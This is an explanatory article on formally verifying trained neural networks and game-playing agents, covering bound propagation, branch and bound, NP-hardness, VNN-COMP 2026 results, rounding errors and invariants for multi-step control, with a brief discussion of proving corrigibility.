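# Formal proofs about trained AI systems, and what Go and StarCraft agents show about them

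## What a proof about a trained system would have to show

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, to show that a system has a stated property in every situation the proof covers. Engineers have applied it for decades to chip designs and small pieces of critical software, where people wrote down every rule the system follows. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their rules. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can prove how most trained AI systems of practical interest will behave, and the question is harder still for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but here it means a single system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, in surroundings its builders did not list beforehand.

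### Learned numbers in place of written rules

A programmer can directly write rules for a computer to play tic-tac-toe well: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the centre. Another programmer can read and dispute each rule.

A neural network for the same game contains no such rules. It takes the board as a list *x* of nine numbers (1 for its own mark, −1 for the opponent's, 0 for an empty square), multiplies them by a table of numbers called weights, adds some further numbers, replaces every negative result with zero, and then multiplies and adds once more to produce nine scores, one for each square:

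scores = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A line of ordinary code then plays the free square with the highest score. If the middle stage has 32 values, the network has 617 adjustable numbers. Training software sets them by playing many games and shifting each number slightly in the direction that would have made good results more likely. Nobody chooses any of these numbers by hand, and usually no single number means "block".

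The training procedure can be short, sometimes a few lines of pseudocode, and mathematicians can prove things about it. But such a proof is about the procedure, while the finished player's behaviour depends on the 617 numbers the procedure produces. Someone who read all of them would still have to do the arithmetic to find out how the network answers a corner opening.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs the system on one chosen case, so a failure proves that a fault exists, but a pass shows only that the system handles that case. Programmers have long accepted this. *Was My Code Provability Post An Inspiration To Joel?* (2007), a software developer's blog post, says that a failing test can prove code incorrect, but that no major advocate of test-driven development has claimed that passing tests prove it correct.

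A proof covers every case in its scope. If the scope is small enough, testing every case is itself a proof. Legal play in tic-tac-toe can reach 5,478 positions, and a laptop can run a small tic-tac-toe network on every position where it has to move. Larger problems have too many cases to run individually, so a verifier (the program that searches for a proof or a counterexample) must reason about whole groups of inputs at once.

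Random sampling is a poor substitute for proof, partly because the inputs that can occur are often a small share of those a program will accept. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares with three possible contents each, which makes 19,683 boards, but most of them could never arise in a game. In larger systems, the share of valid inputs can be close to zero.

### What goes into a proof and what comes out

Any proof of this kind needs three inputs. The specification is the property to be proved, written precisely enough for a machine to check. The environment model is a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts. The system is the object under study, down to the weights and the code around them. For the tic-tac-toe network, moving second, the full statement might be:

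If the network always replies with its highest-scoring free square, it never loses, whatever legal moves the opponent makes.

The specification is that the system does not lose. The environment model is the rules and an opponent who can make any legal move. The system is the 617 numbers and the line of code that picks the square.

Each input can be wrong while the proof stays valid. If the specification required only that the opponent never complete a line, a program that stalled forever on its first move would satisfy it. If the opponent moved twice in a row, the theorem would not apply to that game, because the environment model does not include such moves. The system can also differ from the object in the proof, for instance if the verifier assumes exact arithmetic and the computer rounds. In a blog post about a conversation on software verification, ezyang (2013) describes this last gap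 as routine. On this account, formalising all of a language such as C is not feasible, so people formalise a small fragment of their algorithm and then argue informally that the real implementation is close enough. Even a flawed verification has some value, in this view, because it forces people to state their assumptions.

The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A counterexample to the statement above would be a list of moves that anyone can replay: X takes the centre, the network takes the top-left corner, X takes the top-right, the network takes the top-middle, and X completes the diagonal at the bottom-left. "No answer" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its approximations were too coarse to prove or disprove the statement. It is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

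A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. A verifier that always returns "no answer" is sound but useless. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, implies that no verifier can be both sound and complete for any non-trivial property of what computer programs in general compute. According to ezyang, the verification community nonetheless confined itself until the 1990s to analyses that were both, and failed. One pass through a neural network is easier to verify than an arbitrary program because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic on a computer's finite stock of numbers. Sound and complete verification is therefore possible in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it takes. Safety claims should rest on a sound verifier, because an unsound one can certify a system that fails.

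### The parts of a game-playing agent

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The tic-tac-toe network, combined with the line that picks the highest-scoring move, is a policy. Other policies are partly random and give each move a probability.

A *value network* takes a position and outputs an estimate of the final result, for example a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). *Tree search* uses such estimates to look ahead. The program tries a move, then a reply, then an answer to the reply, estimates the positions at the ends of these lines, and works back to find the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of times the program works through a line of play. In tic-tac-toe a search can follow every line to the end of the game, so it needs no estimates. A search in Go cannot do this,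 so the program depends on what its networks have learned. McAllester (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, found Go interesting because it seems to need intuition "not backed up by proof", with nothing like a complete case analysis behind it. AlphaGo, the Go program built by the company DeepMind, had a neural network that proposed moves.

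A theorem about a network alone also does not automatically apply to the program people run, which combines the network with search. In the same position, the network can play one move without search, another with 100 visits, and a third with 10,000 visits.

The *best response* to a policy is the strategy that does best against that one fixed opponent. *Exploitability* measures how much the best response gains beyond what perfect play by both sides would give:

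exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the policy under study, σ ranges over all possible opponents, *u* is the opponent's average result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and *v* is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In tic-tac-toe *v* is 0, because perfect play leads to a draw.

A second player plays perfectly except when the opponent opens in the top-left corner. It then replies on an edge one time in ten, which loses to correct play. The best response opens in that corner every time, wins one game in ten and draws the rest, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A tester who ran a million games against opponents who open in the centre would see no losses and would record the player as perfect.

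An opponent that beats a policy establishes a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, but an upper bound requires an argument about every possible opponent, including those nobody has thought of. In tic-tac-toe, a proof that a player never loses is also a proof that its exploitability is zero. If the player always makes the same move in the same position, zero exploitability also implies that it never loses, because an opponent could repeat any winning line every time. A partly random player can have zero exploitability and still lose some games. For example, it might play perfectly except that it occasionally throws away a won position after the opponent has blundered. Its exploitability is still zero if an opponent who blunders on purpose to reach such a position loses more often than it wins.

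### Where the question comes from

People who worry about advanced AI have long argued over proof, often on internet forums. In one older thread, a sceptic held that most software only has to be good enough, and that what people can program has always run far ahead of what they can prove about it. The sceptic thought this gap would probably last until intelligent machines arrived, and that AI programs were among the hardest to prove anything about. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would make proof harder still because the machine would produce its own internal structure. The sceptic granted that some code was already verified, as in the automatic checks on compiled Java programs, but said this was far below the level of a system's overall behaviour.

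The replies did not really dispute the lag. One commenter answered that how much verification tools can prove depends heavily on how people write the program, and that the useful research lay in finding programming styles that allow stronger proofs without hampering the programmer. Others in these debates pointed to microprocessor design, where correctness proofs are ordinary practice, and to aircraft, whose safety-critical subsystems are small and physically separate from the entertainment system. Engineers in both industries designed the product so that they could prove things about it. Neither example involves a learned component, so they support designing with proof in mind more than proving things about a network after training.

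A later exchange put the disagreement in terms of a particular program, MuZero, and a particular property, *corrigibility*. It took place in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a chat in early September 2021 between Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AGI, and a group of mostly anonymous guests. MuZero, also from DeepMind, learned Go, chess and Atari video games without being given the rules. Corrigibility roughly means that an AI system lets its operators correct it or switch it off.

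One commenter called any plan that involves proving corrigibility properties of MuZero or similar systems "doomed". The commenter argued that proofs about simpler approximations would not help either, because they could not give reliable guarantees about large models with complex emergent behaviour. The main reason was that realistic assumptions, such as those about humans and their biases, are so hard to formalise. Proving anything about very large models was also far beyond the state of the art, and even verified systems have bugs, though fewer of them. The commenter still thought that being able to state theorems about AGI was absolutely necessary, though nowhere near sufficient.

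The other commenter wanted a theory based on general assumptions about the world and people, such as that physical laws are simple and that humans are approximately rational, rather than theorems that specify a training dataset. Most of its results would be qualitative. Researchers could design architectures to make proofs easier, instead of optimising for capability alone. Some properties might hold for whole classes of architecture, including the most capable ones. The AI might also produce some proofs while it runs. An untrusted heuristic part would propose an action, and a small rigorous part would allow it only if the heuristic part also supplied a proof that the action is safe. Formal verification would be one of many testing methods, used at the end of a long process of theory, experiment and careful engineering.

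The second commenter thought the two differed more in degree than in kind, which seems right. Neither offered a way to prove the existing MuZero corrigible. The main questions are whether a system built for proof could be capable enough to matter, and whether anyone could write down the safety property that the runtime proofs would have to establish. A checker that requires a proof of safety before each action still needs a specification of "safe" and a model of what the action will do.

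Later work has made progress on the specification. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of two theoretical papers, claims the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility over many steps in environments that the agent can only partly observe. The guarantees concern a formal objective, a mathematical statement of what the agent pursues. Showing that a particular trained network pursues that objective would require a separate proof.

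### Games as the easiest case

Games remove several of these difficulties. The rules of Go or tic-tac-toe are exact, so they give an environment model that is correct by definition. Whoever writes the proof can use these rules even for MuZero, which does not have them. The rules also define a win, so nobody has to formalise human preferences to say who won. The best response is also well defined, though it may be hard to compute. For some small games, mathematicians have proved what the result is under perfect play.

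In another forum discussion of MuZero, a commenter argued that the structure of a game keeps the system's learning within bounds, but that this reassurance would not apply to a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself. Programmes for "guaranteed safe AI" would have to build the kind of model for the open world that a game already provides for itself.

In the preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares recalls that people once cited the difficulty of Go and StarCraft, a video game of war and economics, as a sign that AGI was far off. Machines have since learned to play both very well. If proofs about these trained players remain infeasible even though the games have exact rules and a defined win, proofs about a general system are even less likely.

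Four questions help in judging any claimed proof about an AI system:

- **Which property?** "Never loses from the starting position" is a much stronger claim than "never makes an illegal move", and both are theorems about play.
- **Of which object?** The candidates include the training procedure, the bare network, the network with search, and a separate checker that filters its moves.
- **Under which environment model?** A guarantee against every legal opponent is worth more than one against a fixed list of them, and outside a game someone also has to argue that the model fits the world.
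- **At what cost?** The bill includes computing time and expert labour, and also any strength the system loses when its designers make it simple enough to prove things about.

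## Proving a property of a single network computation

The simplest theorem about a trained network concerns one pass through it. Numbers go in, numbers come out, and the theorem limits what can come out. There is no opponent and no sequence of moves. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, gives the general form as a pair of conditions, one on the input *x* and one on the output *f(x)*:

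for every x: if x meets the input condition, then f(x) meets the output condition

The input condition usually describes a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input number. The output condition is usually an inequality, and even a claim about labels can be written as inequalities. Suppose a network gives every possible speed limit a score and reports the one with the highest score. It reports "30" for every image in the box if the score for 30 minus each other score stays positive throughout the box. The verifier therefore has to compute how high or low a value, such as one of these differences, can get over a whole box of inputs.

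### Bounds that pass through the layers

Many verifiers first look for a counterexample, since finding one disproves the property with little computation. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the box and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the property closest to failing, returning to the box whenever a step leaves it. If the search finds nothing, the verifier tries to prove the property.

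A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how the proof works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero, as in the middle stage of the tic-tac-toe network. Only one of these two units can be positive at a time, so f is the distance between the two inputs. The largest value of f is 2, when one input is 1 and the other is −1. The claim to prove is that f is never more than 3.

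*Interval bounds* are the crudest method. The verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2.
3. The sum lies between 0 and 4.

The result is sound, because f never leaves that range, but it does not prove the claim. For f to reach 4, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both have to equal 2, which is impossible. The intervals miss this because they don't track how the two quantities are related. Kwiatkowska notes the same weakness in larger networks, where bounding the worst case one layer at a time gives a set that contains every possible output but may also contain many values the network cannot produce.

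*Linear relaxation* keeps the link by bounding each unit with a formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. If the value *z* entering a unit lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here *l* is −2 and *u* is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives:

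f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 1 = 2

The inputs cancel, and the verifier has proved the exact maximum. For lower bounds, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU. A poor choice of α loosens the bound but cannot make it false, so a verifier can search for the best slopes. α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, according to its developers' account in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of a contest that α,β-CROWN won.

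A small change to the network defeats linear relaxation too:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is again 2 and the interval bound is again 4. The two lines now add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. The claim that g is at most 2.5 is therefore true, but neither method proves it.

Some verifiers pass a more flexible shape than a box through the layers. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes an early example, the 2018 analyser AI², which uses zonotopes (symmetric, flat-faced solids that, unlike these boxes, can be slanted). If every point in the final shape has the property, so does the output for every input in the original region.

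### Splitting a unit into two cases

A unit is undecided over a box if its input can be either positive or negative there. Linear relaxation of a ReLU network is loose because of these units. A decided unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and both functions are linear. Kwiatkowska points out that splitting an undecided unit into its two decided cases makes the approximation of that unit exact.

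For f, the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is larger, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs zero, so interval bounds alone show that f is at most 2. If x₂ is larger, the units swap roles and the bound is the same. The two cases cover the whole box, so f is at most 2 everywhere. Without a split, a verifier that uses only interval bounds cannot prove that f is at most 3, even though this is true.

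*Branch and bound* repeats this as often as necessary. The verifier bounds a region, drops it if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits it and bounds each part. It stops when no region is left, which completes the proof, or when it finds a counterexample. For g, it might first split on x₁ + x₂. If that sum is negative, the first unit gives zero and the second gives at most 2. If it is positive, the linear bound still reaches 3, so the verifier splits again on x₁ − x₂. In one part g equals 2x₁ and in the other it equals x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the proof is complete after three branches.

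The verifier can also split the input box. Halving the range of x₁ lets interval bounds prove that f is at most 3, and halving both ranges lowers the bound to 2. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small networks and units on larger ReLU networks. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so halving each range once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

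A third approach, mixed-integer linear programming, gives each undecided unit a yes-or-no variable and passes the whole problem to a general optimisation program. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) use it in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* because it is exact, whereas bound propagation over-approximates. They first run bound propagation, which takes less computation, to fix some of the variables. They study agents that act over many steps, where copying a network with memory once for every step makes the problem grow very quickly.

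### Why the number of branches explodes

With *n* undecided units there are 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, though some may be impossible. If a network adds up twenty copies of f, each with its own pair of inputs, the total never exceeds 40. With interval bounds, a copy contributes 4 to the bound before the verifier splits it and 2 afterward, so the bound is at least 42 in any branch with an unsplit copy. To prove that the total is at most 41, the verifier has to split all twenty copies in every branch, which makes 2²⁰ branches, or 1,048,576.

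A person would prove once that f is at most 2, then multiply by twenty. Linear relaxation would also prove the property immediately for this network. Proofs take a lot of computation for networks where no available shortcut is good enough, and some researchers try to find new shortcuts by first understanding how a network works.

No method can avoid the explosion on every network unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. The argument uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists up to three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one of them must hold. Nobody has a fast method for solving all such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

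A small ReLU network can encode any such puzzle. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Inputs that make the first output 1 and the second 0 therefore solve the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such inputs exist would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

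The problem is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is also in NP, because once we know which units are on and off in a counterexample, we can check the rest with linear programming. Guy Katz and four colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with exact arithmetic and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

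The result describes the worst case over all such networks, so a particular trained network may be easy to verify. Even encoded puzzles can be easy when they are of modest size. The 2026 contest included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved every one.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated fixes fail.

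Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties the researchers wrote requires the network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Such a property specifies the right advice for a whole region of encounters, which few later benchmarks do. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

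The networks are still used as a benchmark. In the 2026 version, four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. Three verifiers answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. This means that on a quarter of the questions, the network does not do what its specification requires. PyRAT needed less than three seconds on dozens of the questions. Part of the gain since 2017 comes from better hardware, because these verifiers run on graphics cards.

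### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP contest every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The next year's contest had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

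In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions came from a single benchmark of very small networks, and without it the share is 91%. Results differ widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
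| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 min on average |

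α,β-CROWN had no trouble with VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, but failed on 77 of 200 questions about the far smaller transformers. So parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of units that the box leaves undecided matters more, and some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change. How a network represents its function also matters. One benchmark rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

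The contest results also show roughly how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and applies linear bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so splitting does not account for the whole gap.

These percentages depend on which questions the organisers choose. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers removed every image that basic linear bounds could verify. Another set of 60 questions deliberately includes many that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the contest, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60. A score of 94% therefore does not mean that 94% of a typical network's behaviour is provable.

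A good contest record is also not evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples inputs and optimises from the best ones, and its developer states that its "property holds" verdicts are unsound. It still settled all 92 questions in two benchmarks without a penalty. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, the leading tools α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had one and eight answers penalised, respectively. A penalty can mean a missing or invalid counterexample as well as a false proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so most of the verifier is the work of an unverified language model.

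### Most of these theorems are local

Most of the image benchmarks concern *local robustness*. In Kwiatkowska's definition, a classifier is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same label to every point in a chosen region around that input. The definition is popular because it doesn't require a description of what a stop sign or a cat looks like, which nobody knows how to write down.

Such a theorem is much weaker than a proof that the classifier is correct, because it shows only that the label stays the same within a single neighbourhood, and that label may be wrong. In a typical competition problem, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may shift by 1/255 of its range in either direction. That box fills about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images. Although most of that space is noise that no camera will ever record, a new photograph of the same object will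 almost certainly fall outside the box. Kwiatkowska lists this narrow coverage among the field's open challenges and would prefer to consider meaningful changes to an image rather than changes to individual pixels.

Researchers summarise many local proofs as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose label a verifier has proved to hold throughout the box. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make them easier to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Four of them classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With shifts of up to 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for the stronger guarantee of shifts up to 8/255, labelled only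 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

Some properties cover every possible input, mostly for networks with very few inputs. In one contest benchmark, for controllers of simple physical systems, the safety conditions must hold over the entire range of states. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all twelve questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

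In board games, proving a property over a small box around an input is nearly useless. The tic-tac-toe network's inputs are whole numbers, so a box that lets each one shift by 0.1 contains only the position at its centre. A robustness theorem for that box covers no more of actual play than a single test does. A useful theorem about a game-playing network has to cover many positions.

### Transformers and language models

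Current language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and passes them through smooth nonlinear functions, so splitting a unit into two cases no longer makes the computation linear.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the image-classifying transformers in the 2026 contest and deliberately made them small. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The team also replaced standard layer normalisation with a different form. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness on 123 of 200 images.

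Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that figure is doubtful. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. On a different benchmark, where 8 of the 72 questions had counterexamples, ACT received penalties on 7 questions.

The contest's text networks sort sentences into two classes. One set of sentences tests whether a chatbot can recognise that a user is asking if it is human, and the other concerns medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the proposers reduced to 30 values. A network with 128 hidden units then classifies it. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting embeddings. The property to be proved is that the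 classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box. It does not cover the language model that produced the embeddings, and a rewording that nobody tried may land outside the box. Even so, the property was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests larger models, using sentiment classification on BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, and next-word prediction on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The method checks whether the output stays the same when the text's embedding, the numbers that represent it, shifts slightly. Its bounds include a safety multiplier. The researchers checked the certificates by random sampling and attacks. At a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were false. At 2.0, the researchers found no false ones among 450 cases, but the share certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from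 54% to 40%. Because the multiplier rests on these tests, the results are not proofs in the strict sense. The region within that radius is also so small that it may not contain the embedding of any other sentence.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that constraint solving and bound propagation so far apply only to small networks. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees, and nobody has a mathematical model that adequately describes changes in the meaning of text. Citing recent progress in scaling, the paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

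Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is some 8,000 times as many as the GPT-2 in that test and 13 million times as many as the contest's largest image transformer, which has 76,000. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close this gap, because the number of branches can double with every additional undecided unit. Researchers would also still lack a specification. A proof that GPT-2's next word does not change under tiny numerical shifts does not show whether the word is true or harmless.

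### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs above treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Over the real numbers, y equals x whenever x is positive, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.6 for every x between 0.6 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and y is 0 for all of those inputs. The program therefore violates the proven bound, even though the proof is valid for real numbers.

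Trained networks rarely contain numbers like these, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But the errors matter when two scores are almost equal, and an attacker can look for such inputs. In work first released in 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that an exact verifier had certified as robust around certain images and found inputs inside the supposedly safe regions that the running network misclassified.

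The organisers of VNN-COMP faced the same difficulty when deciding which counterexamples to accept. Earlier contests allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked. One verifier could prove the original property while another gave a counterexample that satisfied only the loosened conditions, and the judges might have had to accept both answers.

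The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any tool's claim of a proof. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but its rivals lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so a case very close to the boundary may come out differently on other software or another chip.

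One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too tight. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics cards that PyRAT uses for large networks. Another remedy is for each verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the contest. Such a checker could catch programming errors and careless rounding in the verifier. To cover the deployed network too, the proof would have to model the rounding of the chip and software that run it, including the order in which they add numbers.

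## Proving what an agent does over many steps

An agent's first action changes the situation in which it chooses its second. A proof can show that an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn whenever it should, but that covers only a single piece of advice. It does not show that the two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how both move afterward and on what the network advises next.

A proof about an agent's behaviour over time therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the agent and its environment taken together. If π is the policy and *f* is the environment's response, each step computes:

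next x = f(x, π(x))

Take a drone that should follow a straight line. Here *x* is its distance from the line in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. Every second a tiny network issues a correction, and the wind adds a push *w* between −1 and 1:

π(x) = ½ ReLU(−x) − ½ ReLU(x)

next x = x + π(x) + w

The drone starts within 1 metre of the line, and each correction moves it halfway back. The property to prove is that the drone never gets more than 3 metres from the line.

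A verifier can easily show that if the drone starts within 1 metre of the line, it is at most 1.5 metres from the line after one second. But the next step may then start 1.5 metres away, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### Following the loop step by step

One remedy is *unrolling*, in which the verifier copies the loop once for every step, feeds each copy's output into the next, and treats the chain as one long computation. If *n* units are undecided at each step, *T* steps have *nT* undecided units and up to 2ⁿᵀ combinations of on and off. With ten undecided units per step, twenty steps have up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰.

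*Reachability analysis* avoids the long chain. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the method in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier computes a set that contains every situation the agent could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step, and so on. This keeps the computation manageable, but each set may include situations the agent can never reach, and the errors compound.

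This can happen quickly with interval bounds. They treat *x* and π(x) as unrelated, so they allow for a drone that is 1 metre to the right and steers further right.

| Seconds | Furthest the drone can get | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 8.125 |

After two seconds the bound has passed 3 metres, so the proof fails even though the drone is safe. Linear relaxation preserves the relationship between *x* and π(x), and with the best slopes it gives the exact distances.

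With more than one variable, the shape of the sets causes further error. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around a central point. An upright square must be about 1.41 times as wide to contain a square turned by 45 degrees, so a verifier that stores every set as an upright box must widen the box by that factor at each step. After eight steps every point is back where it began, but the box is 16 times its original width.

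Even when the sets are exact, the proof covers only the number of steps that the verifier has worked through.

### Invariants

An *invariant* can cover unlimited time. It is a set of situations that meets three conditions:

- It contains every situation in which the agent can start.
- From any situation in the set, every possible next step leads back into the set.
- It contains no bad situation.

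For the drone, the positions within 2 metres of the line form an invariant. They include all the starting positions. From 2 metres away, the correction brings the drone to 1 metre and the wind can push it back by at most 1 metre, so it stays within 2. No position in the set is more than 3 metres away, so the drone is safe for as long as it flies. The verifier only had to analyse one step, from a wider range of positions. In a game, the opponent replaces the wind, and every legal reply must keep the game within the set.

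Finding such a set is the hard part. The starting positions alone are not an invariant, since the drone can drift from 1 metre to 1.5. Repeatedly adding the newly reachable positions never finishes, because the distance keeps growing toward 2 metres without reaching it.

A search that starts from the outside and works inward does finish. If the model covers positions up to 10 metres from the line, one step brings all of them within 6 metres, a second within 4 and a third within 3. The drone is therefore safe from the third second onward, and unrolling shows that it is safe before then.

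### Certificates that a second network learns

When the state has several variables, researchers often train a second network to describe the invariant. It gives every situation a number, and the invariant consists of the situations whose number is below a threshold. Such a function is a *barrier certificate*. In the simplest case of the definition that Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) give in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, a function B needs three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η:

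- B(x) ≤ γ in every starting situation.
- B(x) ≥ η in every unsafe situation.
- If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(next x) ≤ δ.

For the drone, B can simply be the distance from the line, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that the agent settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Distance from the line is a Lyapunov function for the drone in still air, because every correction halves it, but not in wind, because a gust can push the drone off the line again.

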